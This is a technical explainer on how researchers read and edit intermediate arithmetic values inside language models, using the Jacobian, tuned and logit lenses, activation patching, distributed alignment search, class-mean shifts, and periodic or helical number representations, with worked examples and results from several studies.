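In the Gemma example, *J-Space* compares the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on the same prompt. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything relevant. This is an outside reproduction of the readout, but it covers only one factual prompt and no arithmetic.

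### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens is an older correction to the logit lens. It also uses one matrix per layer, plus a constant vector, but these are trained to match the model's final prediction. For the prompt `(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =`, the training target at every layer is therefore the model's prediction of 49. If a middle layer holds both a 21 and some hint that the answer is near 50, a lens that outputs 21 scores worse than one that predicts a number near 50. Training therefore favours lenses that show the answer over lenses that show the intermediate steps.

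Gurnee and colleagues show this on a question where the model has to get from Mars to its colour. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards (layers are numbered by percentage of depth), while the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". Before layer 38, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant vector, which is the same for every input.

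They then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, including one on the order of operations in arithmetic. The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediate steps in every set, and it beat the logit lens substantially on order of operations. The ranking was reversed for predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens best at every depth and the Jacobian lens worst. How well a lens predicts the output is therefore a poor guide to whether it can find intermediate values.

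### 21, 42 and 49

In the arithmetic example, Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49 are not visible in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rise in the ranking together until around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. The value 42 reaches first place about eight points of depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers looked at 25 evenly spaced layers, so 21 and 42 reach first place just two sampled layers apart. The earlier joint rise may reflect little more than numbers in general becoming likely.

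In an appendix, the researchers checked this order with a form of activation patching that doesn't use the lens. To change the 21 to another value, say 30, they took the average activation over many problems in which the bracket equals 30 and subtracted the average over problems in which it equals 21. They then added the difference at each layer in turn, one layer per run. This changed the model's answer to match the new value around layer 71 and had no effect earlier or later. The same method worked around layer 79 for 42 and in the last few layers for 49. The two methods agree, which is good evidence that the model uses the values in the order the readout shows, at least for this expression.

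The model can also calculate during an unrelated task. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They read the activations in the middle of "crookedly". Over successive layers, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the word being copied. Neither number appears in the prompt or the copied sentence. Over many similar trials, the target almost never ranked first in the readout if the prompt gave no reason to think of it.

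Such calculations also seem to compete with other content. When the model also had to think of a category such as citrus fruits, the answer to the sum reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95%. The answer and the fruit appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts.

### Swapping two values

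Each row of the matrix W · J(ℓ) is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. These directions can be used to exchange one concept for another. If the two concepts have directions v₁ and v₂, and the part of the activation in their plane is c₁v₁ + c₂v₂, the swap changes that part to c₂v₁ + c₁v₂ and leaves the part perpendicular to the plane unchanged.

Because directions for related tokens overlap, the coordinates c₁ and c₂ differ from the projections on the two directions. Take v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (5.6, 0.8, 8), which equals 5v₁ + 1v₂ + (0, 0, 8). Its coordinates are 5 and 1, but its projections are 5.6 and 4, which would suggest that both concepts are strong. Swapping the coordinates gives 1v₁ + 5v₂ + (0, 0, 8) = (4, 4, 8). The researchers find the coordinates with a pseudoinverse, a generalisation of matrix inversion, and make the swap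 at every token position over a range of layers.

Most of the tests use factual prompts. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the intermediate value "spider" for "ant" changes Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step prompts, the swap moved the matching new answer to the top rank in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

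The direction for "spider" could contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 points of depth earlier than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model first finds the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

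Researchers also tested how much of a concept's effect the lens directions capture. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a probe direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by taking the average activation over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split this direction into a combination of 25 lens directions, which accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder.

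| What the researchers swapped | Matching new answer comes first |
|---|---|
| Lens directions of the two concepts | 60% |
| Part of the probe made up of lens directions | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The small part has more effect than the large one. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept along lens directions. But holding the coordinates at their original values also keeps the old concept in place, which may counteract the swap as well as block that route. So the 6% may understate the remainder's effect in an otherwise undisturbed network.

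For arithmetic, the researchers made swaps on one prompt, (4+17)*2+7, in Sonnet 4.5. To decide what to swap, they drew a graph of how lens directions in one layer influence those in the next. In this graph, the direction for 42 received input from the direction for 21 and, more weakly, from the direction for the word "doubled".

| Swap | Answer the calculation implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 * 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
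| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 * 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 for another number | depends on the number | More likely, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 for another number | depends on the number | Almost none |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that the model uses both 21 and 42 in the calculation. The researchers insert 63 both times, but the answer depends on which value it replaces. If the 63 only pushed the model towards certain outputs, we'd expect the same push in both cases.

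In the last row, changing the 4 and the 17 along their lens directions has no effect, even though the model needs both numbers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition takes place outside the space of lens directions and that only its result appears in that space. The graph is incomplete because most of the influence on the output runs through parts that have no token name.

Evidence from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, is broader but less precise. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to output. This hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. The result is consistent with the model keeping unwritten steps along lens directions, but the experiment doesn't identify any particular intermediate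 value.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache have written a commentary on the paper, which *J-Space* summarises. They see the results as strong evidence that the model makes selected information available for flexible use by many processes. Their concern is the comparison with human consciousness. The commentary isn't wholly independent, since Gurnee and colleagues thank both for feedback on earlier versions.

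### Values the lens misses

The good results on facts don't carry over to numbers in general. In another test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of prompt, such as "the capital of France is". The answer matching the swapped-in word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words.

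Before any swap, the number words were also the weakest of the four groups along their lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may either calculate with small integers outside the lens space or represent them along directions that differ from those of the number tokens. The swaps of 4 and 17 failed in the same way, but those of 21 and 42 worked. Perhaps the lens is better at finding numbers the model has computed than numbers it was given, but one arithmetic prompt isn't enough to tell.

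The lens only has directions for single tokens, so it has none for 21 in a model that writes numbers digit by digit. Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant for longer words, built from average activations just before the model would write the word. It can swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, but it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate value, as the tuned lens does, and they report no test of it on long numbers. The lens also gives only an unstructured list, so a readout containing both 21 and 42 doesn't show which is the result of the bracket and which is the product.

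A concept's high rank in the readout doesn't guarantee that the model uses it for the task. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. When the task was to name a famous author, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

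Conversely, a model can use a quantity that the lens doesn't show. Researchers gave a model passages with line breaks at a regular width, about 46 characters in one case. They swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. This changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length, and from F to S when they asked for its first letter. But when the model simply continued the text, the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt, and the swap didn't change where the line broke. Eleven such passages gave the same pattern. The model must still keep track of the length to break the line correctly.

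## Replacing activations with those of another problem

The model that broke its lines at a regular width used a length that the Jacobian lens couldn't show. Activation patching can test for such hidden values without decoding them first. A researcher runs the network on one problem (the donor) and saves an activation. The researcher then runs the network on another problem (the base), replaces the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

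Suppose the base problem is (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 and the donor is (5 + 17) * 2 + 7. If the activation at the closing bracket holds the 21 that later layers double, replacing it with the donor's activation changes the 21 to 22, and the answer should change from 49 to 22 * 2 + 7 = 51. Any other new answer would be much weaker evidence that the activation holds the 21, since almost any disturbance could change the answer but few would make it 51. A donor that moves the answer further is better, since a disturbed model might well be off by two. With (13 + 17) * 2 + 7 as the donor, the predicted answer is 67.

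Even an output of exactly 51 has other possible explanations. The donor's own answer is 51, so an activation from the equals sign might carry the finished answer instead of the 22. A donor with different later steps can distinguish these cases. If the donor is (5 + 17) * 3 + 1, a transplanted 22 gives 51, while a transplanted answer gives 67. An activation from the closing bracket can't carry the finished answer, because the network hasn't reached the later operands yet. But it might hold 5 and 17 separately for later layers to add, and ruling that out requires replacements that control for copied operands.

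### How much of the effect passes through one component

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) was an early application of patching to arithmetic. It uses causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics. Changing the operands changes the output, and mediation analysis measures how much of that change passes through a given component, called the mediator. The mediators were the outputs of single attention steps and single MLPs at single positions, so each patch replaced what one component adds to the residual stream rather than the whole activation.

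Most of the experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?". The operands ran from 1 to 300, because GPT-J splits larger numbers into several tokens. If r is the donor's answer, r′ the base problem's own answer, P a probability before the patch and P* the probability after it, the indirect effect of the component is

IE = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

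Suppose a patch raises the probability of the donor's answer from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers that of the base answer from 0.60 to 0.40. The first term is 0.08 / 0.02 = 4, the second is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and the indirect effect is 2.25, but the model would still print the base answer. The measure can therefore locate components that push towards the predicted number, but a high value doesn't mean the answer changed. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis with differences in log probability and reached the same conclusions.

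Replacing activations had large effects in the first layer's MLP at the two operands and, at the last token, in the attention steps of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention moves the operands to the last token, where MLPs compute the result. The researchers tested this with pairs of problems that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping the activations of an MLP that adds only information about the result should make no difference, but swapping those of a component that carries an operand can still disrupt the answer, because the network then has to work with a mixture of numbers from the two problems.

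The effect of the late MLPs fell dramatically. Some of that fall may come from the formula. When r and r′ are the same number, it simplifies to

IE = ½ × (P* − P)² / (P × P*)

which is small for any moderate change. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives about 0.017 here, whereas in the ordinary setting it contributes 0.1 through the first term alone. The comparison between layers doesn't have this weakness. With different results, the MLPs of layers 19 and 20 had the largest effects, and with equal results the peak moved to layers 14 to 18. The attention peak stayed at layer 13 in both settings. So the MLPs of layers 19 and 20 probably do add the result, and the attention steps before them probably carry operands.

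One-step sums have no intermediate value, and the models of 2023 did too poorly on longer sums for a good test. GPT-J got fewer than 10% of three-operand questions right, so Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, until it reached about 40%. They found that the effect of the late MLPs at the last token emerged with this training.

### Which components handle which operation

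By 2025, researchers could study models that were fairly reliable at solving expressions with two operations. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B. They used all 32 ways of combining three numbers with two of the four basic operations and a pair of brackets, and kept every operand, intermediate value and answer between 0 and 999.

Scoring every connection between components by patching them one at a time would have taken far too long, so the study used an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG multiplies the difference between the two runs' activations by the gradient (the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly), averaged over several steps between one run and the other. The highest-scoring 1% of connections recovered 85% of the full model's performance on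 average.

At the operand positions, only the first 30 of the 48 layers affected the output. At the last token, the MLPs of layers 31 to 37 contributed to the answer and those of layers 41 to 44 worked against it. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each of which can draw on different positions, and different operations relied on different heads. One head in layer 16 links operators with operands in multiplications. Another, in layer 32, carries the operands of additions and subtractions to the last token, but has no effect or a harmful one when the problem contains only multiplication and division. Moving the brackets barely changed which components mattered.

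To find the order of the steps, the researchers transplanted activations into a neutral problem such as 0 + (0 − 0) = and looked at what the model wrote. If it wrote 4, they concluded that the activation contained a 4. Operands were readable at their own positions and became less readable after about layer 30. Intermediate values and answers were readable at the last token from about layer 31. For nine of the 32 forms, including (a + b) + c and a + (b × c), the intermediate value became more readable, then less readable as the answer became more readable. For 16 forms, the intermediate value and the answer became more readable together. For the remaining seven, including (a + b) × c, which is how the running example begins, the readability of the intermediate value stayed almost constant.

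The reversed form, a × (b + c), is in the group of 16, although it takes the same two arithmetic steps. Perhaps the model computes (a + b) × c another way, such as by multiplying a and b by c before adding, or represents the sum in a form that is lost when the activations are moved into a problem full of zeros. The logit lens showed the same three patterns, but it could also fail to detect a sum in such a form.

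The researchers then tested whether the answer to (X1 − X2) + (X3 − X4) depends on the differences. They replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads with those from a run on another problem and measured how often each value remained readable at the last token.

| Heads replaced | X1 − X2 | X3 − X4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| The 32 most important for the MLP of layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
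| The 32 most important for the MLP of layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Damaging the input of layer 33 hurts the differences and the answer, while damaging the input of layer 36 hurts only the answer. We'd expect this if layer 33 produces the differences and layer 36 combines them. But the damage is measured only as a loss of readability, and the first group of heads may also carry information that the final step needs directly.

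The attention patterns also complicate this account. The top two heads feeding layer 33 draw on X2 and X4, and the top two feeding layer 36 draw on X1 and X3. If layer 33 subtracts X2 from X1, it needs X1 too. The X2 position comes after X1, so it may already contain information about both numbers, or even their difference. Because no differences were readable at the operand positions, Li and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't work step by step from token to token. That conclusion depends on a readout that missed the intermediate value in seven of the 32 forms. Settling this would require replacing a single difference and checking for the new total.

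### Learning which part to replace

A swap of the whole activation replaces everything stored there, including operands and information about the format. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to move just one value by swapping only the part of the activation in a certain subspace, and it learns the subspace from examples. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, write the swap as

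h′ = h(base) + R · (Rᵀh(donor) − Rᵀh(base))

R is a matrix whose columns are k mutually perpendicular directions, and Rᵀh lists the projections of h on them. For example, R can have the single column u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction from the first section. The base activation (15, 15, 2) has projection 21 on u, and a donor activation (10, 20, 5) has projection 22. The swap adds (22 − 21)u to the base activation, which gives (15.6, 15.8, 2). This new activation has projection 22 on u, and its part perpendicular to u is the same as in the base activation.

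Training begins with random directions and leaves the network's weights alone. For each pair of problems, a formula supplies the answer that the swap ought to produce. Suppose we want the subspace for the bracket, the base is (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 and the donor is (13 + 17) * 3 + 1. The target is 30 * 2 + 7 = 67, which is neither problem's own answer. Training adjusts R so as to raise the probability of the target:

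loss = −average of log P(target answer after the swap)

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model writes exactly the target.

An earlier study, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), applied a variant called Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a task about prices. It started with four algorithms that solve the task perfectly but use different intermediate variables. If the task is to decide whether a price lies between two limits, one such variable could be whether the price exceeds the lower limit. The researchers swapped such a variable between two problems in the algorithm to get the target output, and swapped the learned dimensions in Alpaca. The four algorithms normally give the same answers, but changing their intermediate variables affects those answers differently, so swaps can help to tell which algorithm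 the model uses.

Training lets researchers find a value that is spread across many coordinates and shares them with other information, without knowing in advance where it is or whether it forms a line or a circle. But they have to specify the value they expect, and training rewards any directions that produce the target, whether or not the network normally uses them for that value. Testing on new pairs protects against memorised examples, but it doesn't show whether the network normally uses those directions.

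### Two parts of one answer in Gemma

Juan and colleagues applied DAS to Gemma4-12B, a 48-layer model that takes text and images. They wanted to know whether the model represents an answer such as 52 in the same way whether it comes from 17 + 35 or 91 − 39, and whether the problem is typed or drawn in a picture. The four conditions were addition and subtraction in text and in images, with operands and results from 0 to 99. They used only problems that the model answered correctly and told it to write only the number. Each problem has a single step, so the value they swapped is the final answer, not an intermediate value.

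The swaps were made after layer 43, at the last position before the model starts writing. Of the subspace sizes tried (16, 22 and 32 directions), 22 was the smallest that kept at least 90% of the accuracy reached with 32 in every condition. With a separate 22-dimensional subspace for each condition, the model wrote the donor's complete answer in 69 to 86% of swaps.

They then used the subspace from one condition in another, with base and donor activations both from the second condition. The score compares the borrowed subspace with the condition's own, taking a random subspace as zero:

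recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random)

Recovery averaged 77.3% between addition and subtraction in the same medium. It was 53.2% between text and images when the operation stayed the same, and 45.5% over all eight pairings of a text condition with an image condition. Subspaces learned on images worked better in text (57.7%) than subspaces learned on text did in images (33.4%). The model therefore represents numbers along overlapping but not identical directions in the two media.

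The next test concerned the changes between numbers. Let Δz be the difference between donor and base in the 22 coordinates of a subspace. The researchers looked for a rotation Q and a scale factor α such that

Δz(image) ≈ α · Q · Δz(text)

They fitted both on some expressions and tested them on others, by adding the converted change to an activation in the second medium.

| Conversion between text and image, same operation | Recovery |
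|---|---|
| Scaling only | 0.6% |
| Rotation only | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear conversion | 96.3% |

For text to images, α was about 0.65, so the same change in a number moves the activations less when the problem is presented as an image. A random rotation recovered almost nothing.

The 53.2% and 91.4% results are only partly comparable, because direct reuse keeps the first medium's directions, while the converted change goes into the second medium's own learned subspace. The order of the 22 coordinates is also arbitrary in each training run, so some rotation is always necessary and scaling alone fails badly. The 91.4% result does show that the steps between numbers form nearly the same shape in both media, apart from its orientation and size, since otherwise no single rotation would carry over to new expressions.

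A shared figure might only reflect the digit that the model is about to write. Gemma writes 52 as a 5 and then a 2, and its output matrix has one row for each of the ten digits. Only the differences between these rows affect which digit it chooses, and those differences span nine directions. Juan and colleagues used these directions to split each subspace into two orthogonal parts, one with nine dimensions that contains all of the subspace's overlap with the digit differences, and one with 13 that has none. When they removed the digit differences from the subspace, its accuracy fell below 1%. Removing nine random dimensions instead left it between 34 and 79%.

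Swapping the 13 directions alone produced the donor's answer in only 3 to 6% of cases, but these directions did contain information about the number. After fitting a conversion between conditions on 80 of the 100 possible results, the researchers could identify the remaining 20 from these directions 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A random set of 13 directions that did not overlap with the digit differences reached 38.3%, so some of this information is widely spread.

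The test that explains the weak effect uses two donors. The nine digit directions get their content from a problem with the answer 52, and the other 13 from a problem with the answer 57. The first digit stayed a 5, with a probability of 0.965. The complete answer was 57 in 69.2% of trials and 52 in 3.7%. When both parts came from the same donor, the model wrote that donor's answer in 79.9% of trials, which is about the most such an edit can achieve. In a separate run with the shared first digit already supplied, the model's preferred next digit was the 7 in 77.6% of cases.

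They also chose donors whose answers had no digit in common. When they took the nine directions from a problem whose answer is 52 and the 13 from one whose answer is 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6% of trials, compared with 7.5% when they changed only the nine. Copying either donor's complete answer couldn't produce the predicted 57.

Juan and colleagues conclude that the model calculates the whole number first, stores it in the 13 directions and reads it out one digit at a time. The swaps clearly support the claim about the second digit, but they don't establish that later layers read a whole number from the 13 directions, since the units digit alone would explain the redirected answers. Similar patterns appeared when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, so these directions probably hold a number the model is about to output, whether or not it calculated that number.

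The researchers report the same chain of results in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, but the first result was weaker. Even with 32 directions, the swaps produced the donor's answer in only 30 to 40% of cases.

Some supplementary experiments on multiplication come closer to targeting intermediate values. To work out 47 × 6 on paper, we multiply 7 by 6 to get 42, write the 2 and carry the 4, then add the 4 to 4 × 6 to get 28, which makes the answer 282. Juan and colleagues trained subspaces for both 42 and 28 in such problems. Control over the first product was clearest around layer 36, while the second value had a weaker effect over a longer stretch of later layers. The first result is more interesting because the second value always equals the answer without its last digit, so swapping it may just change the answer. Control over the answer was also weaker in multiplication than in sums, so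 the subspaces found for multiplication capture less of what the model uses.

### A digit that comes under control at one layer

A class-mean shift replaces one value with another without a particular donor and without training. With μ(a) for the average activation over all problems where the value is a, the shift from a to a′ is

h ← h + μ(a′) − μ(a)

Gurnee and colleagues changed the 21 in Claude this way. Averaging cancels details specific to individual donors, but it keeps anything that correlates with the value. Problems whose bracket equals 30 usually have larger operands than those whose bracket equals 21, so the shift also includes some of that difference.

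Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, used the method on a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, after training it to do single steps of written arithmetic. In a multiplication step, the model receives a picture of three cells containing two digits and a carry. Given 7, 6 and a carry of 3, it should calculate 7 × 6 + 3 = 45 and output the digit 5 and a new carry of 4. The shifts act at the equals sign, where the model outputs the digit. In 80 multiplication steps and 80 addition steps, Mohsenvand tried to change the model's output to another chosen at random.

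| Shift after layer | Multiplication digits changed to the target | Addition outputs changed to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or any earlier layer | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 18 | – | 31 of 80 |
| 19 | 0 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| 20 | 80 of 80 | 79 of 80 |

In multiplication problems, control over the digit appears all at once at layer 20, one of the model's six full-attention layers (the other 18 use a different mechanism). Mohsenvand concludes that the network determines the digit there. In addition problems, earlier layers have already begun to determine it. The logit lens gives similar depths, with the correct output becoming the top prediction and remaining so from a median of layer 20 in multiplication and layer 19 in addition.

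The sudden jump doesn't show where the multiplication happens, though. The last image token comes after both digits and the carry, so the network could compute the product there, and layer 20 could then copy the digit to the equals sign. A shift at the equals sign after layer 19 would then fail because layer 20 still brings in the original digit. Shifts at the image positions could help determine whether the product is computed there or at the equals sign. As in the Gemma sums, the value is the step's own output, so the experiment locates where a result arrives, not where an intermediate value does.

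### Idle directions and flexible maps

A swap can produce exactly the right answer through directions that the network normally leaves idle. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to subspace methods in 2023. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first holds the value of the bracket. The second holds a copy that later layers ignore. The third is zero in every ordinary run, but if it weren't, later layers would add twice its value to the first:

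value used = first coordinate + 2 × third coordinate

Suppose the base activation is (21, 21, 0) and the donor activation is (22, 22, 0), and we swap along the direction halfway between the second and third coordinates, (0, 0.71, 0.71). The projections differ because the second coordinate, the ignored copy, differs. The swap therefore adds 0.5 to both the second and third coordinates, giving (21, 21.5, 0.5). Later layers use 21 + 2 × 0.5 = 22, and the model answers 51. The accuracy is perfect even though the first coordinate, which the network actually uses, is still 21.

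Two signs reveal the illusion in this example. First, swapping only the second coordinate does nothing because later layers ignore it, and swapping only the third does nothing because it is zero in both activations. Second, the swapped activation has a third coordinate of 0.5, which no ordinary problem produces. Researchers can look for both signs in a real network, at least where they can work out which directions later layers ignore.

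Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that sensible explanations can count as illusions by this kind of criterion. In the Gemma results, someone who checked only the first digit would have dismissed the 13 directions, but the second digit depends on them. A learned direction that seems to have no effect therefore needs to be tested on everything the network writes afterwards. The objection is best treated as a reason for such checks, not as a refutation of DAS.

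The other objection is that a sufficiently flexible map between activations and values can fit almost any algorithm to a network, as Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025. DAS uses a rotation as its map, but the general idea of matching a network to an algorithm doesn't require one. For example, a network might solve (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 as 4 * 2 + 17 * 2 + 7 and never form 21. As long as every problem produces a different activation, a big enough lookup table can still label each activation with the value of its problem's bracket. "Changing 21 to 22" then means replacing the activation with that of (5 + 17) * 2 + 7, which makes the network answer 51. These swaps would succeed every time, and they would succeed just as well for an algorithm with 8 and 34 as its intermediate values.

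The usual defence is to restrict the map. A rotation with a few dozen directions can't store a table of problems, and it has to work on problems that weren't part of its training. The conversion between text and images in Gemma works nearly as well under such a restriction, with 91.4% recovery for a scaled rotation and 96.3% when any linear map is allowed. But the restriction assumes that networks store values in a form that a rotation can isolate. If a network doesn't, DAS may miss a value that the network uses, and finding the value with a more flexible map is weaker evidence that the network uses it. To estimate how much of the success comes from the map, researchers can train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or for an algorithm that the network is known not to follow. A random subspace doesn't measure this, because it isn't trained.

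## How pretrained models represent numbers and add them

Juan and colleagues used 22 directions in Gemma to swap one answer between 0 and 99 for another. A single direction would be enough if the model arranged numbers in order along a line, but not if it arranged them in a circle, as Sun and colleagues found for digits. Researchers therefore want to know how a model arranges its activations for 20, 21, 22 and so on.

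Most of this work uses single sums such as 17 + 35, where the sum is the final answer. A model that computes 21 as an intermediate step toward 49 presumably represents the 21 in the same way as it would a final answer.

### Numbers along a line

Part of the number representation is linear. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the first principal component of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, taken after the first layer, increases almost linearly with the number (with a sharp break at 100). They also fitted a line to the first 50 components, with an R² of 0.997, and tried adding numbers by adding their positions on this line. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself is right more than 80% of the time.

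A rough calculation shows that a fit with an R² of 0.997 is still too imprecise for reliable addition. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the typical error is 29 × √0.003, or about 1.6. Adding two numbers combines two such errors into one of about 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the total is within half a unit of the correct sum only about 18% of the time.

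### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) present evidence that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than as points on a line. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that added along a line would mostly miss by small amounts. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit of the answer, often not the units digit. Levy and Geva also had the model pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. On a noisy line, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 221, but the model was right 94% of the time when the numbers differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds.

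Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on the other 200. From layer 3 on, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%. A probe that treated each number as one of 2,000 points on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. The result for Llama is more surprising because Llama has a single token for every number below 1,000 and so doesn't receive the digits separately.

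To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. The opposite side is five steps away, so moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds digits. A comparable edit along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles do affect the output, but the success rates are low enough that the model may well use other codes too. Because the task only requires copying a number, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these circles to add.

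### Waves with different periods

A circle for the units digit is a periodic code with period 10. A code with period T places the number n at the angle 360° × n / T. In the units-digit circle, 7 is at 252°, and 17 and 27 are at the same angle because they are one and two full turns further around. With period 2, the angle shows only whether a number is even or odd. A code with period 100 resembles a circle for the tens digit, but its angle also changes with the units digit. It places 20 at 72° and 29 at 104.4°, while a tens-digit circle places every number from 20 to 29 at 72°.

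Zhou, Fu and colleagues found signs of such codes in GPT-2 XL in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new ones right. They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention step and each MLP, which gave a score for every number from 0 to 520. They then used a Fourier transform to split these scores into waves with different periods, and found unusually strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

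For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. A wave with period 5 can raise the scores of 103, 108 and 113, and one with period 10 can raise those of 98, 108 and 118. A wave with a long period can favour numbers of roughly the right size. Each wave favours several numbers, but 108 gets the highest score when the model adds the waves together.

The researchers then filtered out long waves or short waves (those with periods of 10.4 or less) from the outputs of the attention steps, the MLPs or both.

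| Waves removed from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs made the model miss by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but it still got the last digit right. Removing the short waves from attention caused errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainders.

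The periodic code comes from training on ordinary text. A GPT-2 XL trained only on the sums showed no strong short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained the same way, but 100% in all five training runs when it was given a pretrained model's number vectors and these were kept fixed. Those vectors make addition easier to learn, but this result doesn't show what method the trained network uses.

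### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the line and the circles into one code. With C for a matrix fitted to the activations, they model the activation for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100)

The paper calls this representation a generalised helix, because a point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix. It has nine terms, one for the line and two for each of the four periods. The study used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which GPT-J got right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

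To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, researchers changed the first number in a problem, then replaced the new number's activation with one computed from the helix formula for the original number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. At the best layer, the original number's real activation raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13 and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement. But principal components did better than the helix on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, which suggests that the model's representation of numbers contains more than the helix.

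Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, a method that earlier researchers had found in small models trained on modular addition. For 17 + 35 it works like this:

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 35 | Sum of the angles | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | An even number |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 after division by 5 |
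| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | Last digit 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 126° | 187.2° | 52 |

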